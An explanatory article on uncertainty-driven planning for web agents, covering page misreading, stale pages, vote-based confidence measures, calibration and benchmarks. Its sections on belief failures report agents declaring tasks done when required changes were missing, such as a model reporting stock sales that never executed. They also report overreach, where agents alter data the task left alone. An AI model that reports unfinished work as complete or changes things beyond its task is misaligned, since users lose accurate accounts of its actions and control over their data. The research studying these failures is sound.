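# Uncertainty-driven planning for web agents: when to act, search or ask for help

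## What a web agent does and what it can be unsure of

A web agent is a language model that carries out a person's instruction by operating websites. It reads pages, clicks, types and navigates, and people use such agents to book travel, fill in forms or update records at work. The instruction is often a single sentence, but the task can take dozens of steps. At almost any step, the agent may have misread a price, have no good reason to pick one of two buttons over the other, or not know which of two outcomes the person wanted.

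Uncertainty-driven planning covers methods in which an agent uses the size and kind of this doubt to decide what to do next. The agent goes ahead when it has little doubt, and otherwise can compare further options, look something up or ask the person. An agent that checked everything would be slow, expensive and tiresome to use, so much of the research concerns when a check is worthwhile.

### The loop

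The agent receives a view of the current page and chooses one action. The browser carries it out and returns a view of the resulting page. In *WebUncertainty*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) write an action as a triple (e, o, v), where e is the element on the page, o is the operation to perform on it, and v is a value if the operation needs one. For example, typing a destination is ("To" field, type, "Lisbon"), and pressing a button is ("Search" button, click), with the value left empty.

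Even a small error rate per step can greatly reduce an agent's chance of finishing a task in such a loop. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) used one set of live-website tasks on which runs averaged 17.4 steps. If an agent chose correctly 95% of the time, independently at each step, and could never recover from a mistake, it would finish a 17-step task about 42% of the time (0.95 to the 17th power). At 99% per step, it would finish about 84% of the time. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so these figures are pessimistic, but the way errors compound can still be a reason to spend more effort on one doubtful step than on the ten routine ones around it.

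Zhang and colleagues model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. It is a decision process because each action changes which pages and options come next, and success depends on the outcome of the whole sequence. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the full state. A page of flights does not show how many seats will be left in two minutes, the fare rules two links away, or whether the site will require a password at the end. The agent has to guess the rest from the current page and the history so far, and act on that guess.

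The person's goal is hidden from the agent in the same way. But every action in this formulation operates on a page element, so the agent cannot ask the person what they want.

### How the page reaches the agent

Developers give agents the page in three main forms, and each leaves different things out.

The accessibility tree is the browser's text outline of a page's elements, provided mainly for the screen readers that blind people use. It lists items such as a button named "Change flight" and leaves out most of the visual layout. Zhang and colleagues used it for their main experiments. HTML, the page's source code, is more detailed and much longer, so Lee and colleagues cleaned it before passing it to their model.

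A screenshot shows the agent what a person would see, and the agent replies with coordinates to click. Some pages can only be used this way. The web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, for example, draw much of their interface as an image, so the page source does not contain a spreadsheet's cells. In *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports results on 52 tasks it built in these applications. Five of the leading models lost no points to clicking, typing or saving, and their remaining errors came largely from misreading the screen.

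Developers also combine these forms of input. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on one browser benchmark with both screenshots and the DOM (the browser's structured model of the page), and on another with screenshots alone.

### "A later flight"

Suppose a user is booked on the 9:40 to Lisbon and tells the agent, "Put me on a later flight." The airline's page lists departures at 11:15, 14:30 and 19:05. The agent can be unsure of at least four things.

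- **The page.** The 11:15 row is pale grey. It may be sold out, or the site may just use pale grey. In a screenshot the agent may even have taken 17:15 for 11:15.
- **The next action.** There are two buttons marked "Change", and one of them probably changes the seat. This is step-level uncertainty: doubt about which single action to take now.
- **The whole task.** The ticket may be of a type that the airline changes only by telephone, which the agent might discover six pages in. Doubt about how the task will unfold, and whether it will succeed, is task-level uncertainty.
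- **The user's wish.** "Later" could mean the next departure, the evening, or tomorrow. The user may or may not be willing to pay a €60 fee.

An agent can easily have one of these uncertainties without the others. It can read the page correctly, know which button to press and face no obstacles to finishing the booking, yet still book the wrong flight. More computation won't help in that case, because only the user knows the missing fact. With the grey row, the user can't help much because they aren't looking at the page, but opening the row will probably settle the question.

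Researchers also classify uncertainty by its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as when the agent has never used this airline's site, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from several options being plausible at once. Papers differ in how they compute the two, and they can be hard to separate. If three departures look acceptable, the uncertainty seems aleatoric because there are several plausible options. But the user knows the answer, so the agent is missing knowledge that it could get by asking one question.

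### What the agent can do, and what it costs

| Response | In the flight example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Press "Change" beside the 11:15 | The damage if it is wrong |
| Search | Generate several candidate actions and compare them before committing | Computation |
| Verify | Open the fare rules and read the fee | Another step or two |
| Clarify | Ask "Later today, or another day?" | The user's attention, and the wait |
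| Stop | Report that this ticket can't be changed online | The task stays undone |

How much harm a wrong action does depends almost entirely on whether it can be undone. An agent that applies the wrong filter can remove it with one click, but if it presses "Confirm and pay" by mistake, the user loses the fee and perhaps the original seat.

Computation is easier to price. Lee and colleagues counted tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers bill for. On a set of tasks that took 8 to 12 steps, their agent used about 96,000 tokens per task when it generated one candidate action at each step, 460,000 with five candidates, and 1.8 million with twenty. The single-candidate figure is roughly 10,000 tokens a step, mostly for reading the page. Looking up one fact on one extra page therefore adds perhaps a tenth to the bill, while generating five candidates at every step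 nearly quintuples it, which is a strong reason to be selective about search.

Spending more does not reliably improve results either. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a set of independent test runs, one agent completed 42.3% of 300 live-website tasks for $171. Another, with a different model and different software around it, completed 40.0% for $1,577. According to an October 2026 notice on the leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page, some of its reported costs are exactly twice the true ones. Even if only the more expensive run's cost was doubled, that run still cost more than four times as much as the other.

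The time per task varies just as widely. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis estimated that the fastest of the top models took 1.5 minutes per office task, the equally accurate Claude Opus 5.5 took 7.8 minutes, and one weaker model took an hour.

There is no standard measure of the burden a question puts on the user's attention. A question that takes five seconds to answer can hold up a task for an afternoon if the user has left the desk. An agent can reduce the delay by working while it waits. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for the model of that name, the model asks when the answer could change the outcome, and in OpenAI's Codex tool it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. This is OpenAI's description of its own product, and it includes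 no measurements. In the flight example, an agent working this way would look up the fees for all three departures while waiting for an answer, but wouldn't pay any of them.

### Entropy, margin and calibration

To act on its uncertainty, an agent must quantify it. A common method is to sample the model several times at the same step and count each sampled action as a vote. p(a) denotes the share of votes for action a.

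Entropy is zero when every vote goes to one action, and grows as the votes spread over more of them. The formula is H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), summed over the actions that got votes. With ten votes:

- Split 9 and 1: H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33.
- Split 4, 3 and 3: H ≈ 1.09.

Margin is the share of votes for the top action minus the share for the second, so here a *small* number signals doubt:

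- Split 9 and 1: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
- Split 4, 3 and 3: 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

Entropy and margin usually rank votes by uncertainty in the same order, but not always. A 5–5 tie has an entropy of 0.69 and a margin of zero. Five votes for one action and one each for five others give an entropy of 1.50 and a margin of 0.4. The scattered vote is therefore more uncertain than the tie by entropy but less uncertain by margin, so an agent that pauses based on one measure will pause at different steps from an agent that uses the other.

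Entropy and the margin both measure how much the model's samples agree, but the samples can agree on the wrong action. If all ten samples choose the 11:15 because it is the next departure, entropy is zero and the margin is 1, even though the user may have wanted an evening departure.

Calibration brings in the facts. It is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often the agent is right. Take 50 actions to which an agent attaches 80% confidence:

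- If 40 turn out right, the agent is well calibrated at that level.
- If 30 turn out right (60%), it is overconfident by 20 points.

In a recent test by Artificial Analysis, an agent's report that it was done was a poor guide to whether anything had gone wrong. Agents were told to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of 400 finished attempts that had lost points, 349 (87%) still reported the work as done and named no limitation. This is rough evidence, since a full calibration figure would also need the flawless attempts and a stated probability for each attempt.

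Running the task again would not always have exposed the error. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong on every attempt. Voting among repeated samples could miss such mistakes for the same reason.

### The benchmarks, and where scores stand

Four benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) recur in this literature.

*WebArena* (2023) has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of realistic sites, such as a forum and a code repository, so that changes to live sites and bot-blocking tests can't spoil comparisons. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The research group OSU NLP maintains Online-Mind2Web and grades its tasks' difficulty by the number of steps a human needed, from 1–5 for easy to 11 or more for hard. In tau-bench, the agent does customer service. It talks to a language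 model playing the customer, calls the company's software directly and has to follow a policy manual.

The highest recorded scores are mostly from early 2026. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, which a vendor of browser software compiles from published results, lists top scores of 98.5% on WebVoyager and 88.2% on tau-bench. It also lists 74.3% on WebArena, from a February 2026 system built on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2. On Online-Mind2Web, the company Browser Use reports 97% for its own agent, and OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4 in March. The order of those two scores means little because the companies used different automatic judges, and even the judge that OSU NLP recommends produces success rates 3.8 points away from those of human graders. But scores on Online-Mind2Web have risen far too much for grading differences to explain the increase. *An Illusion of Progress?*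 (April 2025), which introduced the benchmark, found that most agents completed only about 30% of its tasks.

The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher than these figures, but their makers have switched to other tests. In February, Anthropic reported WebArena and a successor to tau-bench for Claude Opus 4.6. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 listed none of the four, and neither did OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies now report OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, where Astra scores 72.6% with partial credit at roughly 40 minutes a task. The top models complete 98% of Artificial Analysis's own office tasks, and the company considers the other public browser benchmarks close to saturated too.

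*ClawBench* (2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live platforms, including tasks that involve submitting or changing something. That spring's frontier models did substantially worse on it than on the older benchmarks, though newer models have since overtaken them.

High scores are also little evidence that an agent can handle the kind of doubt in the flight request, because benchmark builders tend to remove it. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, repaired faulty grading and clarified ambiguous instructions. Zhang and colleagues kept 129 WebVoyager tasks and left out the open-ended questions. Both choices make scoring fairer but give an agent less reason to ask questions. Of the four benchmarks, only tau-bench includes a user who can answer them, and it doesn't involve reading web pages.

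## Acting on a misread page: how it happens and how to catch it

An agent working from a screenshot of an airline's page can misread 11:15 as 17:15, press the button beside it and book the user on a flight six hours too early. Every click works because the agent made its mistake earlier, when it read the page.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, classified mistakes like this using the failures of three open models on two collections of recorded phone-app tasks. They call the mistakes hallucinations, and their definition leaves out bad luck. Let π(a) be the probability that the agent gives to action a, and Q(a) the result to expect from taking a and then acting as well as the available information allows. If a* is the best action, then a is a hallucination when both of these hold:

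- π(a) > π(a*), so the agent prefers a to the best action.
- Q(a*) − Q(a) > δ, so a is worse by more than a small tolerance δ.

"Best" here means best given what the agent has seen. If the airline changes tickets only by telephone and the page doesn't mention it, pressing "Change" is reasonable and not a hallucination. Nobody can calculate Q for a real app, so human experts judge whether the agent's action was bad, seeing only what the agent saw.

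### Elements that aren't there

In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the agent has to go back to the previous screen. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that reads images and text, describes a back arrow in the bottom-left corner and clicks there, but the corner is empty. The model apparently filled in the arrow because many screens have one. It should have used the phone's own "back" command.

The consequences of a misreading depend on how the agent identifies its target. If it gives coordinates, the click lands on whatever is at that point, often without an error. Agents that read the page as text usually refer to an element by an identifier such as "a51". If the agent makes up an identifier that isn't on the page, the browser software returns an error, so this is one of the easiest misreadings to catch, although it still wastes a step.

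Longer page descriptions lead some models to invent more identifiers. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 model configurations on 330 tasks from WorkArena, a benchmark of office chores such as filling in forms and ordering equipment on the business platform ServiceNow. Each configuration did the tasks once with the accessibility tree and once with HTML. For GPT-5.1, switching to HTML raised the input from about 6,700 to about 56,700 tokens a step. The table gives the share of tasks completed for seven of the configurations.

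| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 39.7% | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% |

Enomoto and colleagues counted the actions that failed in the browser to find out why the models diverged. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b referred to nonexistent elements far more often, while GPT-5.1 did so only slightly more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash made many more of these errors when limited to 128 thinking tokens, but not when allowed 16,384. So a stronger model, or one that thinks for longer, can make up for the longer input.

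The stronger models also benefited from the extra text. The HTML in this experiment included layout information that the accessibility tree lacks, such as the z-index, a number that decides which of two overlapping elements lies on top. With HTML, every model in this comparison clicked an overlapping element instead of the target less often, especially the stronger ones. Enomoto and colleagues suggest that these models use the z-index to work out what is in the way. They didn't remove the z-index values and run the tasks again, so other details in the HTML may explain part of the gain. Formatting alone doesn't explain it, because GPT-5.1 still did 13.3 points better with HTML when they put the accessibility tree in the same tagged format.

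The gains came mostly from filtering lists, sorting them and reading charts. Filling in forms usually went worse with HTML, even for some of the strong models. These results come from one business platform and from agents that use identifiers, so they can't be generalized to agents that click on coordinates. Today's leading models are stronger than any in the table, so they would probably do better with the longer input, but a developer running a small model to save money can expect it to do worse.

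### Misread functions, states and relations

More often, the element exists but the agent misunderstands it. In one of the phone-app cases, the agent needed to drag a slider to adjust a "tint" setting but tapped the most prominent button instead. An agent could easily make the same kind of error with the airline's second "Change" button, which changes the seat.

The agent can also misjudge the state of the page. In another case, the screen showed that three digits of a PIN had already been entered, but the agent started entering the third. Other agents typed into a field without first clicking it, or started work while the page was still loading. On the airline's page, an agent makes this kind of error if it treats a grey, sold-out row as available.

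Jin and colleagues separate errors about the whole screen from errors about one element by asking whether acting on the element would change the state. Misreading a loading spinner is an error about the screen because the spinner only displays the state, while misreading a play/pause button is an error about the button because it controls the state. They count overlooking a button that is there as misreading its properties, because in their cases the agent generally knew what it was looking for and failed to recognise it.

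Agents can misread the relations between elements in any grid layout. To book 8 p.m. on Sunday 5 May, an agent has to find the cell where the right row and column meet. In a list of flights, it has to match each fare to the button on the same line. Jin and colleagues also count badly aimed clicks as this kind of error. One agent correctly decided to press "Continue listening" but clicked on an empty part of the screen. Researchers can separately measure how sure a model is of a click's position.

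These are four of the eight types in the classification: screen state, element existence, element properties, and relations. The other four are reasoning errors, in which the agent ignores the instruction for the current step, contradicts its own history or plan, reasons badly, or makes up a fact about the world. The two groups overlap a good deal, so annotators could give one mistake up to three labels. For example, the agent that typed into an inactive field could have seen from either the screen or its own list of past actions that it had not clicked there.

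To estimate how common hallucinations are, Jin and colleagues had language models judge the agents' outputs, after testing the judges on cases the researchers had labelled. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the researchers about 90% of the time on whether there was a hallucination, and 81% of the time on its type. Using this judge, they found hallucinations in 57.5% of the outputs of Qwen2.5-VL, 54.5% for GUI-Owl and 41.3% for UI-TARS-1.5. The last two models were trained specifically to operate screens. These rates don't represent ordinary browsing, because the models are small, with about seven billion parameters each, and the researchers chose situations in which agents tend to go wrong. The rates also depend on the judge, and two others put GUI-Owl at 39% and 42%. The types of error are perhaps more informative than the totals. Qwen2.5-VL had most trouble with relations between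 elements, while UI-TARS-1.5 perceived the screen better but more often ignored the instruction for the current step.

Training can reduce some of these errors. The researchers trained each model on 9,000 examples to describe the screen, relate it to the goal, decide on an action and then check that the action matched the decision. By the same judge's count, the rates fell to between 21% and 25%. Qwen2.5-VL ended at 25.0%, and a version that went through both training stages without the structured format ended at 35.8%, so the format accounts for about a third of its improvement. The training examples came partly from the same phone-app collections as the classification, so it is unclear how far the gain carries over to websites. The final check compares the action only with the agent's reasoning. If the agent has read 17:15 and decided to press the button beside it, the check will pass.

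### Pages that change while the agent is thinking

An agent captures the page, spends some seconds deciding, and then acts, but the page can change in the meantime. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and partly covers the spot the agent was about to click. A person would see it appear and wait, but the agent chose where to click before the advertisement loaded.

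The content of a page can also change while its layout stays the same. In one test case, an agent is told to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. It sees a price of $500, but the price refreshes to $700 while the agent is deciding to buy. In other test cases, the last item in stock sells, or a one-time login code expires before the agent can submit it.

Jiang and colleagues describe the problem in terms of what an action refers to. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. The agent plans in state s₁ and acts in state s₂, and the action goes wrong if Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂). A click on coordinates lands on whatever is at that point, so any shift in the layout can redirect it. A click on an identifier still reaches the element if it moves, and usually fails without hitting anything else if the element is gone. Identifiers don't help in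 the ticket example, because the "Buy" button is the same and only the price has changed.

The test results fit this account. The researchers ran ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites, and every agent acted on an outdated page in at least one kind of case. Agents that acted through identifiers often handled layout changes, but no design was safe against changed values or expired codes.

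The remedy is to check the page again just before acting. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the browser records changes to text, elements and sizes while the agent is deciding. If it has recorded none by the time the agent is ready, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels the action and tells the user that the page has changed. This shortens the period in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. Jiang and colleagues report that the check substantially reduces unintended actions and adds negligible running time.

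Under this rule, though, any recorded change cancels the action, so a ticking counter in a corner of the page could block a harmless click. The agent could reread the page and decide again without bothering the user, but if the page keeps changing, it might do so forever. The record also covers only changes that have reached the browser. If another customer takes the last seat and the page hasn't refreshed, the record stays empty, and the airline's server has to refuse the booking.

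### Believing that an action worked

The last error comes after the action. The agent presses "Save", sees a green message and moves on, but the site has stored nothing. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of this error.

They built working copies of seven kinds of site, including Gmail, Amazon, Booking and a patient portal, and wrote 519 tasks. Each agent attempted every task twice, once on the normal site and once on an altered version. The instruction and the definition of success stayed the same, so the difference between the two runs measures the effect of the alteration. Each alteration had to resemble something that happens on real sites, and a competent user had to be able to notice it and work around it. Some alterations added near-identical products or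 shuffled a list. Others made the server slow, produced a temporary error, or returned a success message for a change the server had not stored.

The software scored each run by comparing the site's stored data before and after, not by what the agent reported. The agent passed only if it had made every required change and left protected data alone. If the task was to mark five invoice emails as read, the agent would fail if it marked only four, or if it marked all five and an unrelated one.

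Six of the nine agents read the page as text, each using a different model: Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI. The other three saw only screenshots and used Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Every run had a limit of 40 actions. All of these models now have stronger successors.

The alterations lowered the text-based agents' success rates by 22.9 percentage points on average. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. The rate for people, who tried 140 of the tasks, fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on their first attempt and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they immediately repeated the task.

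Across the nine agents, 3,469 runs on altered sites failed. Fixed rules sorted 3,037 of them as follows.

| Label | What the rules look for | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading success | The agent declared the run finished, a required change was missing, and its last piece of reasoning contained a word such as "saved", "sent" or "done" | 1,454 |
| Premature finish | The same, but without any of those words | 433 |
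| Retry loop | At least five identical actions in a row | 790 |
| Plan collapse | The run ended within five steps without a declaration | 24 |
| Overreach | The agent declared the run finished and made every required change, but also altered something it should have left alone | 336 |

Most of the remaining 432 runs went on for more than five steps and ended without a declaration, and the analysis leaves them out.

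Yin and colleagues group the first two labels as "belief failures". These make up 75% of the text-based agents' classified failures (1,380 of 1,841), or 66% if the 250 unclassified failures are included in the total. Only 42% of the screenshot agents' classified failures were belief failures, while 57% were failures to act, mostly clicking the same thing over and over. The screenshot agents completed at most 34% of even the unaltered tasks. Such trouble with clicking is probably becoming less common, since the leading models in Artificial Analysis's later office tests lost no points to it.

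In a typical case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item on the Amazon copy. It submitted the return, received a success response and ended the run at its fifth step without opening the order to check, but the site had recorded no return. In a longer case on a copy of the trading site Robinhood, the same model had to sell its worst holding and buy more of its best. The site marked the orders as "pending" and never carried them out, but the agent reported that it had sold the shares and placed both orders successfully.

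#### What the labels can't tell

Under the rules, an agent counts as having a false belief if it used the action for finishing a run while a required change was missing, even if its last message admitted a problem. The rules therefore don't measure what the agent believed. Most agents that knew they had failed probably used a separate action for reporting a task as impossible, but the rules include no check for this.

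The distinction between the first two labels is even weaker, because it depends on a list of ten words. An agent that reasons "I have submitted the form" is labeled misleading success, while one that reasons "I have finished this task" is labeled premature finish. So the figure of 1,454 does not mean that a misleading message on the page fooled an agent 1,454 times. Yin and colleagues rely only on the combined count.

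The order of the rules also hides some causes. A sixth label, for runs with at least three failed actions, was never assigned because every such run had already matched an earlier rule. An agent that invented several elements, gave up and declared itself finished would appear in the table only as a false success.

Some of the "false beliefs" may not be false. One task asks for the cheapest item in Electronics, which is a $7.99 charging cable. The altered site adds three more products at exactly $7.99, but the scoring accepts only the original. The instruction gives no reason to prefer the cable, so an agent that buys one of the others has arguably done what the user asked, yet the rules count it as a belief failure. This may not be an isolated case, since near-identical items are the most common element of the alterations (294 of 963). The human results also suggest this, since people still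 failed about a fifth of the *unaltered* tasks on their second attempt.

### Why a confidence threshold misses many of these errors

A simple way to use uncertainty is to pause whenever confidence falls below a set level. This works for misreadings that make the agent uncertain. Suppose an agent samples ten votes at each step and pauses when the margin is below 0.5. If the page has two buttons marked "Change", the votes might split six to four, giving a margin of 0.2, and the agent would correctly pause.

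If the model consistently reads 11:15 as 17:15, though, all ten votes pick the wrong row and the agent goes ahead. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that stops this step would also stop every step where all ten votes are right.

Jin and colleagues define a hallucination as the agent preferring a bad action to the best one, whether or not it shows doubt. If four of ten votes go to the bad action, three to the best and three to another, the agent is hallucinating but visibly unsure. It is also hallucinating if all ten go to the bad action, but then it shows no outward sign of doubt.

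An agent's confidence is based on the page it captured, so it can't reflect later changes. If the page is stale and a price has changed, taking more votes on the same capture will only produce agreement on the old price. Even a well-calibrated agent might be confident when it sees a false "Saved" message, because that message is true on most sites.

None of these experiments recorded vote shares or stated confidence alongside the errors, so how many misreadings fall on each side is unknown. The closest evidence comes from how Yin and colleagues' agents ended their runs. Four of the six text-based agents declared themselves finished in 99% to 100% of the altered runs, whether or not they had succeeded, so the declaration is nearly useless for telling success from failure. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did so in only about 65% of runs, partly because some ran out of time. But their declarations were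 no more reliable, since 55% and 58% of their declared successes were failures, compared with 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These failure rates come from sites altered to cause trouble and would be lower in ordinary use.

### Checks that don't depend on confidence

Some checks use the page or the site itself and do not depend on how sure the agent is. For example, the browser returns an error when the agent uses an identifier that does not exist, and the agent can recheck the page just before acting.

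V-GEMS, an agent built to find information on websites (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *See and Remember*, 2026), checks whether each page is usable by scoring its text for quality, relevance and structure. If the score is too low, it also looks at an image of the page. If it lands on an error page or a plainly irrelevant one, it goes back. On 680 questions, its average success rate was 0.65, against 0.49 for the agent it was based on. V-GEMS also gained a counter and a record of the pages it had visited, so only part of that improvement can come from checking pages.

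An agent can catch some failed actions by comparing the page before and after each one. If a click should have added a row and the page is unchanged, the click probably failed. Enomoto and colleagues tested something close to this by giving agents a list of what had changed at each of the last nine steps. With the accessibility tree, o3-mini's success rate rose from 39.7% to 46.1%, and that of GPT-5.1 at low effort rose from 49.1% to 53.3%. One of the nine configurations did very slightly worse. Agents with a record of past pages also tended to repeat the same action less often. Listing only the changes took about a third as many tokens as including nine full pages. The agents could ignore the list, so requiring them to make the comparison might work better.

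Before declaring success, the agent rereads the saved state by opening a page that the site builds from its stored data. After adding something to a cart, it opens the cart, and after requesting a return, it opens the order. In the flight example, it would load the list of the user's trips and compare the date and time with the request. A success message on the page where it made the change isn't enough, because that message may be wrong. The check usually takes a step or two.

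The evidence for rereading is strong but indirect. False success responses were the main feature of 504 of the text-based agents' runs, and 354 of those runs (70%) failed. When the researchers increased the number of save attempts the site ignored, from none to three, all three agents they tested succeeded less often with each increase. An agent that kept rereading and retrying would have saved successfully. But the researchers recommend this remedy without having tested it, and their instructions already told the text-based agents to verify that the task was complete before finishing, so a general reminder evidently isn't enough. Software around the agent could reject a "finished" response until the agent has reloaded the relevant page, though that also needs testing.

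Rereading also wouldn't prevent most of the failures in that experiment. Those 354 runs are about 17% of the text-based agents' failures, although some other alterations also included ignored saves. An agent that picked the wrong one of several similar products will find it in the cart and notice nothing wrong, unless it compares the product's details with the user's own words.

An agent that looks only for the change it meant to make will miss changes nobody asked for. Such overreach accounted for 18% of the text-based agents' classified failures. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use a broader check to select training examples for a family of small web agents. On simulated sites, they save the database before and after a run and list every row that differs. A language model then judges whether the run made the changes the task called for and no others. An agent on someone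 else's website can't read the database, but it can often do part of this check by looking through the order history or the folder of sent messages.

Checking after an action can only catch a mistake once it has happened, which is enough if the agent can undo it. But if the agent has paid for the 11:15 by mistake, the list of trips will show the error too late, so the agent should reread the time and price before pressing "Confirm and pay".

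## Measuring uncertainty about the next action

No measure of confidence will catch a mistake the agent makes consistently, but at many steps the agent's uncertainty is detectable, as it may be with the airline's two "Change" buttons. Developers can choose from four main signals to detect it.

| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost per step | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among sampled actions | Any model, run several times | One model call per extra sample | Mistakes that all the samples share |
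| Token probabilities | A model that reveals how likely each token was | Almost nothing | Whether the doubt is about the action or only its wording |
| Stated confidence | Any model, plus a line in its instructions | A few tokens | Errors the model has no inkling of |
| A probe of internal activity | Access to the model's internals, and past runs with known outcomes | Almost nothing | Situations unlike the past runs |

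Researchers have mostly tested these signals on different tasks and models, so a higher score for one signal doesn't necessarily mean it is better.

### What the number should predict

An agent's 80% confidence can refer to its next step or to the whole task. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a proposed action will advance the task, before the agent carries it out. This is a natural thing to estimate before acting, but someone has to define what counts as a correct step. An agent changing a flight, for example, might go through "My trips" or the booking search. If the scoring accepts only one route, an agent that confidently takes the other will look overconfident.

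In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent's confidence at each step should instead match the probability that the run eventually succeeds, given everything that has happened so far. This avoids the problem because success is easier to label. However, the confidence then combines doubt about this step with doubt about every later one. An agent could be certain which "Change" button is right and still give the task a 40% chance of success, because the airline may require a phone call.

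*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can't get the probability of finishing a task just by multiplying the agent's confidence in each step. Suppose a task has two steps, and the agent is right 80% of the time at each and reports 80% confidence. If the errors are independent, it finishes 64% of its runs. If both errors always occur in the same runs, it finishes 80%, and if they never do, it finishes 60%. The agent's confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases.

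Two scores come up repeatedly in these experiments:

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** groups predictions by confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. Zero is best.
- **AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

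AUROC matters more than ECE for deciding when to pause, since a threshold is only useful if bad steps score lower than good ones. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) describes a small coding agent that solved 35.6% of its Python tasks. A confidence score fitted to the agent's average token probability had an almost perfect ECE of 0.002, but its AUROC of 0.52 was barely better than chance. The score probably gave every run a value close to 36%.

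### Agreement among sampled actions

CATTS, a method from Lee and colleagues, samples several actions at every step of a web task. It merges those that mean the same thing, then counts each sample as a vote for its action.

Clicks are easy to merge because two clicks on the same element carry the same identifier. Text is harder because samples can word the same answer differently. For example, one may end the task with "N/A" and another with "Not found". A separate model call groups such entries when they perform the same operation on the same element. The model is instructed to keep entries apart if in doubt, so searches for "apple store" and "apple id login" remain separate actions.

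With five samples, three of the possible results look like this:

| Votes | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.05 | 0 |

From the second row to the third, the entropy rises by only about a tenth, while the margin falls from 0.4 to zero. The margin is therefore better for detecting ties.

Five votes can also be too few to reveal uncertainty. If the model leans 80/20 between the two "Change" buttons, all five samples will agree about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), and the step will look certain. Using ten samples reduces this to about 11% of the time but doubles the amount of sampling.

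Skipping the merge causes the opposite error. If all five samples give up on a search, but three answer "N/A" and two answer "Not found", the raw votes split 3–2. That gives an entropy of 0.67 and a margin of 0.2, even though the samples agree.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of merging on GoBrowse, a set of 341 fairly short web tasks, with an agent that carried out the most popular action at each step. Without merging, its success rate was 83.3% with either one or eight samples and 80.1% with 32. Merging raised the rate at eight samples to 84.5%, but at sixteen the difference was only 0.3 points. They also cite a rise from 84.8% to 94.9% on the forum tasks, but that compares one sample with eight, so it reflects voting as well as merging. Merging seems worth doing, though these gains are small.

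Lee and colleagues sampled the next action ten times at each step on WebArena-Lite, a 165-task selection from WebArena. The samples agreed completely (zero entropy) at about 40% of steps, but disagreed seriously at about 49%, with entropy above 0.6 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which is well behind today's leaders. A stronger model might produce more consistent samples, but they wouldn't necessarily be correct more often at those steps.

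Failed runs had higher entropy and lower margins than successful ones, and the gap widened at later steps. This is the basic evidence that split votes are informative, but it concerns whole runs. Without labels for individual steps, it can't show that the agent went wrong at the step where the votes split. Hard tasks could cause both the disagreement and the failure. The disagreement could also come after the mistake, because an agent that has reached a useless page has no good action to agree on. The widening gap fits that explanation rather well. The results of acting on the signal do support it, however. Agents that asked the model to pick among its own candidates only when the votes split did better than agents that asked it at every step.

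### Token probabilities

A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so we can estimate its uncertainty about an action from a single sample. A common summary is perplexity, exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p), where p is the probability of each token and the sum runs over the n tokens of the action. A perplexity of 1 means no uncertainty. Four tokens at 0.9 each give a perplexity of 1.11, and if one of them drops to 0.3, it rises to 1.46.

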